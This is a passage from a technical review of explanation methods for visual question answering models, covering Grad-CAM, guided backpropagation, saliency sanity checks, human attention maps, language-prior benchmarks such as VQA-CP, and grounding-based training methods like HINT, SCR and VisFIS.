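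$$G^{l} = [h^l > 0]\cdot G^{l+1} \quad \text{(ordinary)}, \qquad G^{l} = [h^l > 0]\cdot[G^{l+1} > 0]\cdot G^{l+1} \quad \text{(guided)},$$

where a bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The guided version therefore blocks every negative gradient it meets at a ReLU.

Suppose a pixel feeds two active ReLU units with a weight of 1 each. The score for "yellow" rises by 2 for each point of the first unit's output and falls by 5 for each point of the second's. The true gradient is $2 - 5 = -3$, so brightening the pixel lowers the score. Guided backpropagation replaces the −5 with 0 and returns +2. The result is not the gradient of the score, and even its sign can be wrong. People used the method because it gives much sharper pictures than the ordinary gradient. The question side of the 2015 model has no ReLUs, so Goyal and colleagues treat the values for words as true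 gradients.

The occlusion maps were made by covering one cell of a 16 by 16 grid at a time with a grey patch while keeping the question fixed, so each map takes 256 runs of the model plus the original run. In one example where words were dropped from the question instead, "vegetable" was the most important word for the answer "broccoli".

Across the validation questions, words such as "what" and "how" were the most likely to rank as most important, followed by adjectives and nouns. Goyal and colleagues had expected this of a "sensible" model and took it as a good sign. But they were judging plausibility, and the result also fits a model that relies on language priors, since "how many" alone narrows the answer to a number.

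Covering a cell or dropping a word often changed the model's answer altogether. Goyal and colleagues report that the number of such changes correlates with the model's accuracy and correctly predicts whether the model succeeds or fails 72% of the time. They give no baseline, but the model answers about 58% of test questions correctly, so always predicting success would be right very roughly 58% of the time. The 72% therefore suggests that an answer's stability carries some information about whether it is correct, and could be useful as a warning signal. It is not evidence that the maps highlight the right regions, because the number of changes does not depend on which cells caused them. An answer that scores only slightly above the next one will change easily and will often be wrong, wherever the evidence for it lies in the photograph.

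### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended class activation mapping to networks with non-linear layers after the last convolutional grid. Class activation mapping multiplies each unit's grid of responses by the weight that connects the unit to the answer. Most networks have no such single weight, so Grad-CAM uses an average gradient instead. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the response of unit $k$ at grid position $(i,j)$, $y^c$ is the score of answer $c$, and the grid has $Z$ positions, then

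$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

The heatmap is $L^c$. The ReLU discards positions with a negative total because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to show only evidence for the answer. When only an average and a linear layer follow the grid, $\alpha^c_k$ is the class activation mapping weight, up to a constant. In other networks it is only a linear approximation to the later layers, and the values in the map need not add up to the score. The method can be used without altering or retraining the network.

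Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016), in a shorter paper also called *Grad-CAM*, applied the method to the same 2015 VQA model. They asked it "What color is the firehydrant?" about a photograph of a fire hydrant with a yellow cap. The heatmap for the answer "red" covers the red lower part, the one for "yellow" covers the cap, and the one for "yellow and red" covers the whole hydrant. Guided backpropagation gives nearly the same picture for every answer. Multiplying this picture by the heatmap, pixel by pixel, gives a sharp picture that does depend on the answer, which Selvaraju and colleagues call Guided Grad-CAM.

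Grad-CAM's use of gradients limits it in two ways. If the score for "yellow" has levelled off, the gradients are zero, as in the one-input network that Sundararajan and colleagues used, and the map is blank. In a model that multiplies image and question features, the map attributes the whole product to the image. Suppose the score is $f = qv$, where $q = 2$ comes from the question and $v = 3$ is the average of a single unit's responses over a grid of $Z$ positions. Each position gets $q/Z$ times its response, so the map adds up to $qv = 6$, although the image contributes nothing without the question.

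To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues compared an image classifier's heatmaps with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They concluded that Grad-CAM is more faithful than all existing methods. The ranking supports this conclusion, but all the correlations are low, and occlusion is an imperfect reference because it misses evidence that appears twice in the photograph.

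Selvaraju and colleagues also tested whether heatmaps help people. In photographs containing two kinds of object, people who saw only the heatmap identified the object it was meant to explain in 61% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation. In another experiment, a classifier trained to tell doctors from nurses did well on photographs from the image search that had supplied its training data, but worse on others. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and in the training photographs 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of photographs per class the same, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. This is stronger evidence for the maps than a convincing picture, because they led to a guess about the model that a change in the training data then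 supported.

### Where people look

Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) collected the human maps for *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*. They showed people a blurred photograph and a question, and asked them to sharpen the regions needed for the answer by rubbing over them with the mouse. The regions each person sharpened form their attention map.

Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task and had other people answer the questions from the partly sharpened photographs. In the first version, the people sharpening the photographs did not know the answer and often stopped too early, for example after finding two of three players. The second group answered 75.2% of the questions correctly. In the second version, the sharpeners knew the answer, and accuracy rose to 78.7%, close to the 80.0% for the original photographs. In the third, they also saw the original photograph,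 and accuracy fell to 71.2%, perhaps because they found it hard to imagine what someone who hadn't seen it would need. Das and colleagues chose the second version and collected maps for 58,475 question-photograph pairs for training and 1,374 for validation.

To compare two maps, they scale both to 14 by 14 cells, rank the cells of each map by value, and compute the correlation between the rankings. Goyal et al. and Selvaraju et al. used the same procedure and the same 1,374 pairs for their heatmaps, so the results can be compared directly.

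| Map | VQA model it explains | Mean rank correlation with human maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random values | none | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 2015 model | 0.136 |
| Occlusion | 2015 model | 0.173 |
| Attention weights | stacked attention network | 0.249 |
| Attention weights, question level | hierarchical co-attention network | 0.264 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2015 model | 0.292 |
| A bright spot in the centre | none | 0.458 |
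| Predicted eye fixations | none | 0.497 |
| Another person's map | none | 0.623 |

Goyal and colleagues concluded that a VQA model may implicitly attend to relevant regions even without an attention mechanism. Selvaraju and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from Grad-CAM's correlation of 0.136. But the three results for the 2015 model range from 0.136 to 0.292, so the correlation depends heavily on the method as well as the model.

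The predicted eye fixations come from a program trained to predict where people look when they view a photograph freely for three seconds. The program does not use the question, yet its maps match the human maps far better than any VQA heatmap does. A bright spot in the centre, the same for every photograph, matches them almost as well. People tend to photograph things in the middle of the frame and to ask about those things.

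Das and colleagues therefore removed every human map that correlated positively with the centre map. On the remaining pairs, the correlation with human maps fell to −0.063 for the predicted fixations and 0.038 for the stacked attention network, but was still 0.114 for the question-level weights of the hierarchical network. So these attention weights agree with the human maps for reasons other than a shared preference for the centre, but only slightly.

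### Attention weights as explanations

In an attention model, the image encoder outputs a vector $v_i$ for each region. The model uses the question to compute a weight $a_i$ for each region. The weights add up to one, and the model passes the weighted sum $\sum_i a_i v_i$ on to the rest of the network. These weights can be shown directly as a heatmap. The case for reading them as an explanation is that they are part of the computation, unlike a heatmap calculated afterwards. If a region's weight is zero, its vector adds nothing to the sum.

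A weight measures how much of a region's vector enters the sum, not how the vector affects the answer, so it can misstate the region's importance. Suppose one region has a weight of 0.9 and its vector would add 1 point to the score for "yellow" at full weight, while another has a weight of 0.1 and its vector would add 20. They contribute 0.9 and 2 points, so the region with the smaller weight matters more. A contribution can also be negative, so a bright region on the heatmap may be evidence against the answer. Even if the model gets its answer from the question alone, the weights still add up to one and produce a heatmap.

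A model may also compute several sets of weights. The hierarchical network in the table computes one from single words, one from phrases and one from the whole question, and nothing in the architecture identifies one of them as the explanation. Das and colleagues call attention "simply an intermediate variable" that the model produces to reduce its error on the answers, and say it is fortuitous that some of the maps are interpretable. The weights still correctly describe one step of the computation, but a claim about the answer also requires following what the later layers do with the weighted sum.

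### Scrambling the weights

If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the heatmap. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests and applied them to image classifiers, but not to VQA models.

The model randomisation test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down one layer or block at a time. After each step, it compared a new heatmap with the original. The maps from the ordinary gradient and Grad-CAM changed, while those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same however many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM had the highest correlation with occlusion in the test by Selvaraju and colleagues, so the two checks gave conflicting results for it.

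Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After many layers had been randomized, the outline of a bird was still visible and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But the signs were scrambled almost at once, so the correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the surviving outline to the multiplication by the input, since a bright digit on a black background still looks like a digit when multiplied by random numbers. An overlay that shows only absolute values would hide the change in signs, and Goyal and colleagues also took absolute values before comparing their maps with the human ones.

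For the data randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. Its gradient and Grad-CAM maps differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Its guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and a viewer could easily have mistaken them for a sensible explanation.

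"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) compares importance maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. The two look similar partly because of the network's architecture. In a network with one small convolutional filter, a ReLU and a sum, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which ReLUs around it are active. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so edges show up in the gradient map even if the filter is random.

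The evidence that Grad-CAM passes is mixed. One measure Adebayo and colleagues used, SSIM, compares the local structure of two images. By this measure, the Grad-CAM maps for the large ImageNet classifier stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed.

### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, derive the failure of guided backpropagation mathematically. They begin with a network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU, a linear output layer and random weights. Let $y^{(j)}$ be a patch of the image, $w^{(i)}$ a filter, and $V_{ij,k}$ the output weight that connects filter $i$ at patch $j$ to answer $k$. The guided map at patch $j$ is then proportional to

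$$\sum_i \max(V_{ij,k},\,0)\; w^{(i)}\,[\,w^{(i)}\cdot y^{(j)} > 0\,],$$

and adding up these pieces, each in its own place, gives the whole map.

The bracket keeps only filters that point to the same side as the patch. The filters are random, so when there are many of them, their components in other directions cancel and their average points in the direction of the patch. The factor $\max(V_{ij,k}, 0)$ is never negative, so it averages to a positive constant. The map therefore reproduces each patch approximately, so it is close to the input image regardless of the answer $k$. With the ordinary gradient, the output weights keep their signs, so positive and negative terms cancel and only noise is left.

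Training changes the map, but the map still doesn't depend on the network's answer. The filters in the first layer of a trained network mostly detect edges, so patches without edges produce little response and disappear from the map. Later convolutional layers remove more of the background, leaving what looks like a clean drawing of the object. Nie and colleagues call this partial image recovery.

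Their experiments agree with this account. They altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the classifier VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The ordinary gradient map changed a great deal, while the guided map stayed almost the same. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a similar stability for Grad-CAM and counted it as a strength. They had altered a photograph of a cat and a dog until VGG-16 labelled it "airliner", and found that the Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still marked the right animals. Selvaraju and colleagues drew maps for the old labels, however, whereas Nie and colleagues drew them for the new one. The scores for the animals may have stayed high while the score for "airliner" overtook them. Still, the heatmap for "boxer" did not show that the network now gave that label a probability of about $10^{-20}$.

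Nie and colleagues also loaded the trained weights only up to a certain layer of VGG-16 and left the later layers random. Once the convolutional layers had their trained weights, the guided map looked almost the same whether the later layers were trained or random. The 2015 VQA model combines the question with the image only after all of the image network's convolutional layers. If the account carries over to that model, the guided map of the banana photograph should look much the same for "What color is the banana?" as for a question about the table. Nie and colleagues did not test this, but it fits what Selvaraju and colleagues observed, that guided maps hardly change with the answer in VQA.

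### Why agreement with people is not enough

A human attention map depends on the photograph, the question, the answer and the person who drew it, but not on the VQA model. If scrambling the model's weights leaves the guided backpropagation map unchanged, the map's correlation with the human maps is also unchanged, even though the model can no longer answer anything. Correlation with human maps therefore cannot detect the fault that Adebayo and colleagues found. Among the methods applied to the 2015 model, it ranked guided backpropagation first and Grad-CAM last, although Grad-CAM did better under randomisation.

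The bright spot in the centre explains no model, yet it agrees with human attention better than every VQA heatmap in the table, so high agreement does not show that a map is faithful. Low agreement is just as hard to interpret, since a faithful map of a model that relies on a language prior will disagree with the human map. Das and colleagues asked whether models use the same regions as people. Comparing maps with human attention can answer that question, but only if there is already other evidence that the maps are faithful.

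### Replies to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the results depend on the images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained network and a random one might both respond to the digit, and a perfectly good method would then give similar maps for both. In their terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained model learns and which images the researcher uses for the comparison. They propose to average over tasks $t$ that could have produced the image $x$:

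$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x).$$

Here $S(x; M)$ is the heatmap for image $x$ and model $M$, $M_t$ is a model trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random model. Adebayo and colleagues in effect used only the natural task.

Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one object determined the label. They trained a network on these images until it was right about 77% of the time. Both the ordinary gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for this network, and both objects for a random one. Both methods pass this test, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

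This result disproves the claim that guided backpropagation is always independent of the model. The problem remains for ordinary classifiers, where a scrambled network still gives the same picture. The result is also compatible with the account by Nie and colleagues, in which trained convolutional layers determine which patches remain in the picture. When a network learns to ignore baboons, those layers can learn to filter them out. In the 2015 VQA model, the image network stays fixed during training and the relevant object changes with the question, so its layers could not learn to filter out irrelevant objects in the same way.

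Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but they think the tests may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. Passing proves little, because a heatmap of random noise generated from the network's weights would change completely whenever the weights changed, yet explain nothing. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore treats the randomisation test as a necessary condition.

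It is also unclear what counts as passing. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that for some methods, the similarity measures detected a change even though the maps looked much the same. The test is still used despite these problems. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a new type of image classifier and reports two correlations alongside example pictures.

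### Worded explanations

Some VQA systems explain an answer in a sentence, such as "because the man is riding a wave on a surfboard". If a system learns to write such sentences only by imitating people, they may be plausible but unrelated to how it got its answer. In *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, Wu and Mooney (2018) tried to prevent this by training the system to base its explanation on the same image evidence as its answer.

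Wu and Mooney's system first divides the photograph into objects. Grad-CAM then gives each object two numbers, one for its importance to the answer and one for its importance to the probability of the explanation's words. The faithfulness score is the cosine between the two lists. During training, Wu and Mooney discarded human explanations that had a low score or belonged to questions the model answered wrongly, which left about 15,000 of the 29,459 in their dataset. They also added a term to the training objective that rewards a high score.

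The average score was 0.38 when they trained on 15,000 randomly chosen explanations, 0.45 with the filtered explanations, and 0.56 when they added the reward. The last increase is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the training optimised the quantity that the test measures. So they also used LIME, a method that hides random sets of objects and fits a linear model to the changes in the answer. They measured how similar the objects mentioned in the explanation were to the two objects that LIME found most important. This score rose from 0.601 to 0.651 and then to 0.705. LIME does not use gradients, so this result is more independent of the training, although the measure also gives credit for an object that only resembles the right one.

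The Grad-CAM score cannot be more reliable than Grad-CAM itself. If the answer score has levelled off, the gradients are close to zero and the direction of the answer's list of importances means little. The cosine also ignores the size of the importances. Suppose the importances of three objects are (0.02, 0.01, 0) for the answer and (4, 2, 0) for the explanation. The cosine is 1, although the image hardly affects the answer. A model that answers from a language prior could therefore get a perfect score for a sentence about the photograph. The score does not depend on what the sentence claims about an object, as long as the evidence lies in the same place, so "because the banana is ripe" and "because the banana is unripe" could both score well.

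*Benchmarking Faithfulness*, a master's thesis (Ambsdorf, 2022), proposes a similar score that uses integrated gradients because Grad-CAM has trouble with levelled-off scores. It also covers the words of the question, which Wu and Mooney left out. To test the score, Ambsdorf took a system that produces both an answer and an explanation, and removed inputs that let the explanation part work without the evidence behind the answer, which should have made the explanations more faithful. On a dataset for judging whether a sentence follows from a photograph, the score rose for the text but not for the image. On the VQA dataset that Wu and Mooney used, it rose for neither. Either the change did not make the explanations more faithful there, or the score did not reflect the improvement, and the score alone cannot show which. Replacing Grad-CAM with integrated gradients also removes one source of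 error but brings back another, the choice of a baseline.

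## 2016–2024: shortcuts in the data and attempts to train them away

A heatmap over a photograph explains little if the model would have given the same answer without the photograph. One way to measure how much an input matters is to train a model without it. Agrawal and colleagues did this for each of the two inputs in 2015, and Zhou and colleagues reprinted the accuracies (in percent) next to their own model's.

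| Input | Yes/no | Number | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 64.01 | 0.42 | 3.77 | 28.13 |
| Question words only | 75.66 | 36.70 | 27.14 | 48.09 |
| Both | 75.55 | 33.67 | 37.37 | 52.64 |

Adding the image to the question words raises accuracy by only 4.5 points. All of this gain comes from questions whose answer is something other than yes, no or a number, such as "What color is the banana?" The image makes no difference on yes/no questions and slightly lowers accuracy on number questions.

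An image-only model cannot know whether to answer with a color, a number or "yes", so its best strategy is usually to give the most common answer. Goyal and colleagues report that answering "yes" to every question scores 27.38% on the validation data. The image-only accuracy of 28.13% on test questions is hardly better, so it does not mean that the image decides 28% of the answers. The two single-input accuracies also add up to 76.2%, far more than the 52.6% for both inputs together, so accuracy can't be divided between image and question the way iBOWIMG's answer scores can.

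The questions are so informative because of how people ask them. "Tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" is the right answer to 39% of those that begin "How many". The question writers were also looking at the photograph, so they asked "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" only when there was one. Goyal and colleagues found that answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" gives an accuracy of 87%.

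### Two photographs for each question

Goyal and colleagues built VQA 2.0 to weaken these language priors. They balanced each question separately, by pairing its photograph with a similar one that gives the question a different answer. A model that receives only the question has to give the same answer for both photographs, so it gets at least one of them wrong. If they had only made every answer equally common across the dataset, a model could still have used the link between a question's wording and its answer. For example, the answer is "yes" to 98% of the questions that begin "Is there a clock" and "no" to 69% of those that begin "Is the man standing".

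The balance is imperfect because 22% of the questions have no second photograph, and for about 9% the most common answer was the same for both photographs. Goyal and colleagues then trained and tested several models on the old and new data.

| Model | Old training data, old test | Old training data, balanced test | Balanced training data of similar size, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.21 | 41.40 | 41.47 |
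| 2015 product model | 54.40 | 47.56 | 49.23 |
| MCB | 60.36 | 54.22 | 56.08 |

They conclude from the drop between the first two columns that the models had learned language priors. The size of the drop supports this. The question-only model lost 6.8 points, as did the product model, which also receives the image, and MCB lost 6.1. The models' lead over the question-only model hardly changed, as one would expect if the lost accuracy had come from the question.

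Training on balanced data raised the accuracy of both models that use the image by nearly two points, but did not change the question-only model's accuracy. The improvement must therefore come from better use of the image, alone or in combination with the question. The gain is modest, and the question-only model still reaches 43.01% when trained on the full balanced set, which is about twice as large.

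### Changing the priors between training and test

A model can still benefit from priors in VQA 2.0 because each type of question has a similar distribution of answers in the training and test data. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) removed this advantage by dividing the same questions differently. The researchers grouped questions that share both their opening words and their answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go into one group if both answers are "white", but a dog question answered "black" goes into another. They then assigned each whole group to either the training or the test set, choosing groups so that nearly all the words and answers in the test set also occur in the training set. The resulting datasets are called VQA-CP, for "changing priors", and version 2 uses the questions of VQA 2.0.

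| Model | VQA 2.0 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 32.06 | 8.76 |
| Question only | 43.01 | 15.95 |
| 2015 product model | 51.61 | 19.73 |
| Stacked attention network | 52.02 | 24.96 |
| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 |

The model in the first row would score zero on VQA-CP if the ten people who answered each question always agreed. The other models all lose between 23 and 32 points, so they depend heavily on the frequencies in their training data. They may still be able to recognise the right answer in the image. In an additive model, for instance, the image part of the score can favour "black" but be outweighed by a word part that favours "white".

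Accuracy on VQA-CP also depends on more than how well a model uses the image. MCB answers 41% of the benchmark's yes/no questions correctly, which is worse than chance, because the priors it learned in training favor the wrong answers at test time. Anything that weakens a model's preference for common training answers can therefore raise its accuracy, even if the model uses the image no better.

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues responded with a new architecture, GVQA. One part of the network recognises visual concepts in the relevant region, such as "black", "dog" and "furry". This part receives the question without its opening words, so that it cannot learn which answers usually follow them. Another part uses the whole question to predict the kind of answer needed, such as a colour, and GVQA returns the concept that fits. GVQA does better than the stacked attention network on VQA-CP, and a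 user can inspect the recognised concepts and the predicted kind of answer. However, the separation has to be built into the model, so it doesn't help explain or correct an existing one.

### Which question words the answer depends on

Accuracy can show that a model uses the question, but not which words it uses. Mudrakarta and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a VQA model that answers 61.1% of the original validation questions correctly. Generic words such as "there", "what", "how" and "doing" most often received the largest share of the attribution, while nouns often received very little. The model correctly answers "very" to "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", and gives the same answer to "how fast are the bricks speaking on either side of the building".

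They then ranked words by how often each one received the largest share in a question, and deleted all words except those at the top of the ranking. With only the word "color" left, the model kept more than half of its accuracy. Most of this remaining accuracy requires no words, since questions without "color" become empty under this procedure, and the model keeps 44.3% of its accuracy even when every question is empty. In absolute terms, accuracy is about 27% with empty questions and at least 30.6% with "color", so the word adds about 3.5 points or a little more.

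The model's 27% accuracy on empty questions does not support the inference by Mudrakarta and colleagues that it relies largely on the image. Always answering "yes" would give the same accuracy without using the image or the question, and the image-only model scores a similar 28.1%. Testing the inference would require removing the image and keeping the question. The nearest available evidence suggests the opposite, since question-only models reach 48% on this dataset. However, those models were trained without images, so their accuracy measures how much the questions reveal about the answers, and this model may use less of that information.

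Another test replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun that usually receives a small share of the attribution, such as "childhood" or "copyrights". Among the questions the model originally answered correctly, 75.6% kept the same answer. The model is clearly insensitive to many subjects, but the percentage is hard to interpret on its own. If a photograph shows mainly a banana, "yellow" is still the most sensible guess for "What color is the childhood?". A comparison with nouns that receive large shares would have helped show whether the attributions had identified the words that matter least.

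The strongest experiment does include such a comparison. Mudrakarta and colleagues prefixed every question with phrases that contained words with large attributions but didn't change the question's meaning. As controls, they used phrases whose words had low attributions.

| Prefix | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.1% |
| "what is the answer to" (attack) | 31.7% |
| "in not many words" (attack) | 32.5% |
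| "in not a lot of words" (attack) | 35.5% |
| All three attacks combined | 19% |
| "tell me" (control) | 51.3% |
| "answer this" (control) | 55.7% |
| "answer this for me" (control) | 49.8% |
| All three controls combined | 46.9% |

Together, the attacks lowered accuracy by 42 points and the controls by 14. Length does not explain the difference, because "in not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words. So the attributions helped to predict how the model would behave on new questions, which is better evidence for a method than a convincing picture. But the test used only three attack phrases and three controls, all written by hand. Words like "many" and "what" are also common in questions, so a researcher might have chosen them from a frequency count. A comparison with prefixes chosen that way would show how much the attributions contributed.

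The baseline also limits what the attributions can establish. It removes the question text but keeps the image, and the study excludes questions that get the same top answer when the question text is removed. The ranking therefore shows which words matter when the answer depends on the question, but it cannot be used to estimate how often the model ignores the question or how much it relies on the image.

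### Training on human evidence

One could try to train a model directly to base its answers on the right evidence. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) trained a VQA model to match its attributions to the human attention maps that Das and colleagues had collected. The maps cover about 6% of the training data.

The model, known as UpDn, is an attention model in which an object detector picks out the regions. HINT gives each region $r$ a human importance, which is high if the human map is brighter inside the region than outside it. The importance of the region to the network is a sum of gradients,

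$$\alpha_r = \sum_i \frac{\partial o}{\partial P^r_i},$$

where $o$ is the score of the correct answer and $P^r_i$ is entry $i$ of the region's vector. Whenever two regions are in a different order of importance for the network than for people, the training objective adds a penalty equal to the difference between their $\alpha$ values. The usual penalty for wrong answers remains in place.

On VQA-CP v2, HINT raised the accuracy of UpDn by 7 points to 46.73%. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues also applied the same penalty to the attention weights. The weights became more like the human maps, but the model relied on language priors as much as before. They attribute this to the layers after the attention step, which can produce an answer without using the image even when the weights are on the right regions. Gradients depend on those layers too, so a penalty on gradients should be harder to satisfy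 without changing the decision.

But a gradient sum doesn't fully measure how much the answer relies on a region either. Suppose a region's vector has two entries, and the answer score rises by 5 for each unit of the first and falls by 5 for each unit of the second. Then $\alpha_r = 5 - 5 = 0$, even though changing the region could change the score a lot. Training can make these sums rank regions as people do without making the answer depend on the regions as a person would expect.

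Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, pointed out that a model asked "What is the man eating?" may be correctly sensitive to the banana when it scores "banana" and still answer "hot dog", because that answer is more common in the training data. The banana region may even support "hot dog". Their method, SCR, therefore has two penalties. The first applies when the correct answer is more sensitive to some region outside a set of relevant regions than to the most influential region inside it. The second applies when a wrong answer outranks the correct one and is more sensitive to that most influential region than the correct answer is.

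SCR reached 49.5% on VQA-CP v2 when the relevant regions came from explanations that people had written, and 49.1% when they came from human attention maps. It reached 48.5% without human evidence, using only objects whose names matched nouns in the question or answer. Human evidence added at most one point over this automatic method, which was an early reason to doubt that it explained the improvement.

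### Random evidence works as well

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested the doubt directly. They trained UpDn with HINT and SCR as before, but replaced the human evidence. In one version they inverted it, so training rewarded sensitivity to the regions people found irrelevant. In another they gave each region a random importance, redrawn on every pass through the training data. The table gives accuracies on VQA-CP v2, averaged over five runs.

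| Training | Training set | Test set | Test: yes/no | Test: number | Test: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn alone | 84.0 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 12.0 | 47.2 |
| HINT, human evidence | 73.9 | 48.2 | 65.2 | 13.8 | 47.5 |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 71.2 | 48.0 | 67.2 | 13.5 | 47.1 |
| HINT, changing random regions | 71.9 | 48.1 | 67.1 | 13.9 | 46.9 |
| SCR, human evidence | 75.9 | 49.1 | 70.3 | 11.5 | 48.0 |
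| SCR, irrelevant regions | 75.7 | 49.2 | 73.4 | 11.5 | 46.4 |
| SCR, changing random regions | 69.6 | 49.2 | 74.7 | 12.2 | 45.1 |
| Penalty for any answer, on 1% of the data | 78.0 | 48.9 | 69.8 | 11.3 | 47.8 |

With random evidence, HINT gained 8.0 points over UpDn instead of 8.1, and SCR gained 9.1 instead of 9.0. The kind of evidence made no statistically significant difference to overall accuracy. So the improvement on VQA-CP does not require the model to learn where the evidence is.

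Shrestha and colleagues propose that the extra penalties make the model forget its language priors. Accuracy on the training set falls by 8 to 14 points, as expected if the model fits the training data less closely. The gains on the test set are almost entirely in yes/no questions, where the more common answer is "no" in training and "yes" in the test. To check their explanation, they removed visual evidence altogether. They penalised a model, on a fixed 1% of the questions, for giving a high score to any answer, right or wrong, and it did about as well as the others (last row of the table).

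On ordinary VQA 2.0 data, HINT with human evidence lowered validation accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. Better use of the image should have raised accuracy or at least kept it steady. The drop is consistent with the model forgetting the priors, which are still useful here because they are similar in the training and validation data.

On "other" questions, SCR scores 48.0% with human evidence and 45.1% with random evidence, but the overall accuracies don't show this difference because the random version makes up for it on yes/no questions. The human evidence may therefore have carried some useful information, although SCR with human evidence scores less than a point higher than UpDn alone on "other" questions.

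Shrestha and colleagues also examined how much the training had changed the attributions by measuring the rank correlation between the model's region sensitivities and the human importances. The correlation was 0.01 for UpDn and only 0.10 after HINT with human evidence. When that HINT model answered correctly, its most influential region was among the three most relevant ones in only 30% of cases, compared with 20% for SCR. The experiment thus refutes researchers' explanation for the gains on VQA-CP, but it leaves open whether a model would improve if training did make it rely on human evidence.

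The benchmark is also part of the problem. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found that researchers had designed almost all published methods for VQA-CP specifically to do well on its test set. They call this an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Anyone who knows that answers common in training are rare in the test set can raise a model's accuracy by making it avoid them. Three members of the team also carried out the random-evidence experiment, so the two criticisms are not independent, but the argument about the benchmark still holds.

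### Replies to the negative result

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) accepted random evidence as a proper control and looked for a training method that would pass it. Their method, VisFIS, uses human evidence in four ways. It trains the model to answer correctly when it receives only the relevant regions, and to spread its probability evenly over all answers when it receives only the irrelevant ones. It also trains the model's attributions to be near zero for irrelevant regions and to resemble, overall, the importance humans assigned to each region.

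They tested VisFIS on three datasets. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes with exact outlines of the relevant objects, GQA has photographs with questions generated from detailed annotations, and VQA-HAT has the questions for which Das and colleagues collected human maps. They used only the "other" questions from VQA-HAT, which excludes the yes/no questions that had produced the earlier gains. The table gives UpDn's accuracy on test sets with changed priors.

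| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 36.80 | 31.80 | 28.76 |
| Answers from random subsets of regions | 39.08 | 31.65 | 29.34 |
| HINT | 37.96 | 31.99 | 27.38 |
| SCR | 37.31 | 31.61 | 28.26 |
| VisFIS | 43.78 | 34.88 | 31.21 |
| VisFIS with random evidence | 33.28 | 29.93 | 27.51 |

VisFIS improves on the best model without human evidence by 4.7 points on CLEVR-XAI, and by less on the other two datasets. It also raises accuracy on test sets with unchanged priors, from 71.4% to 72.8% on CLEVR-XAI, so its gains cannot come only from forgetting the priors. HINT and SCR help little or not at all here, which agrees with the findings of Shrestha and colleagues. VisFIS brings a smaller gain for LXMERT, a stronger model in which image and question vectors interact over many layers. LXMERT's accuracy on CLEVR-XAI with changed priors rises from 73.8% to 74.8%.

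The random-evidence control can be expected to harm the model, though, because it trains the model to answer from regions that may not contain the answer and to be unsure when it receives regions that do. The fall to 33.28% is evidence that the content of the human maps matters to VisFIS, but the comparison with 39.08% is the fairer measure of the method's benefit.

VisFIS is more accurate than ordinary UpDn on CLEVR-XAI, but its attributions agree less with the human importances, scoring 22.7 against 28.8 on a scale where 100 is a perfect rank correlation. More human-looking heatmaps therefore don't explain its higher accuracy. Training only for agreement with people raises the agreement score to 37.2, but accuracy under changed priors is then 41.6%, lower than with all four objectives.

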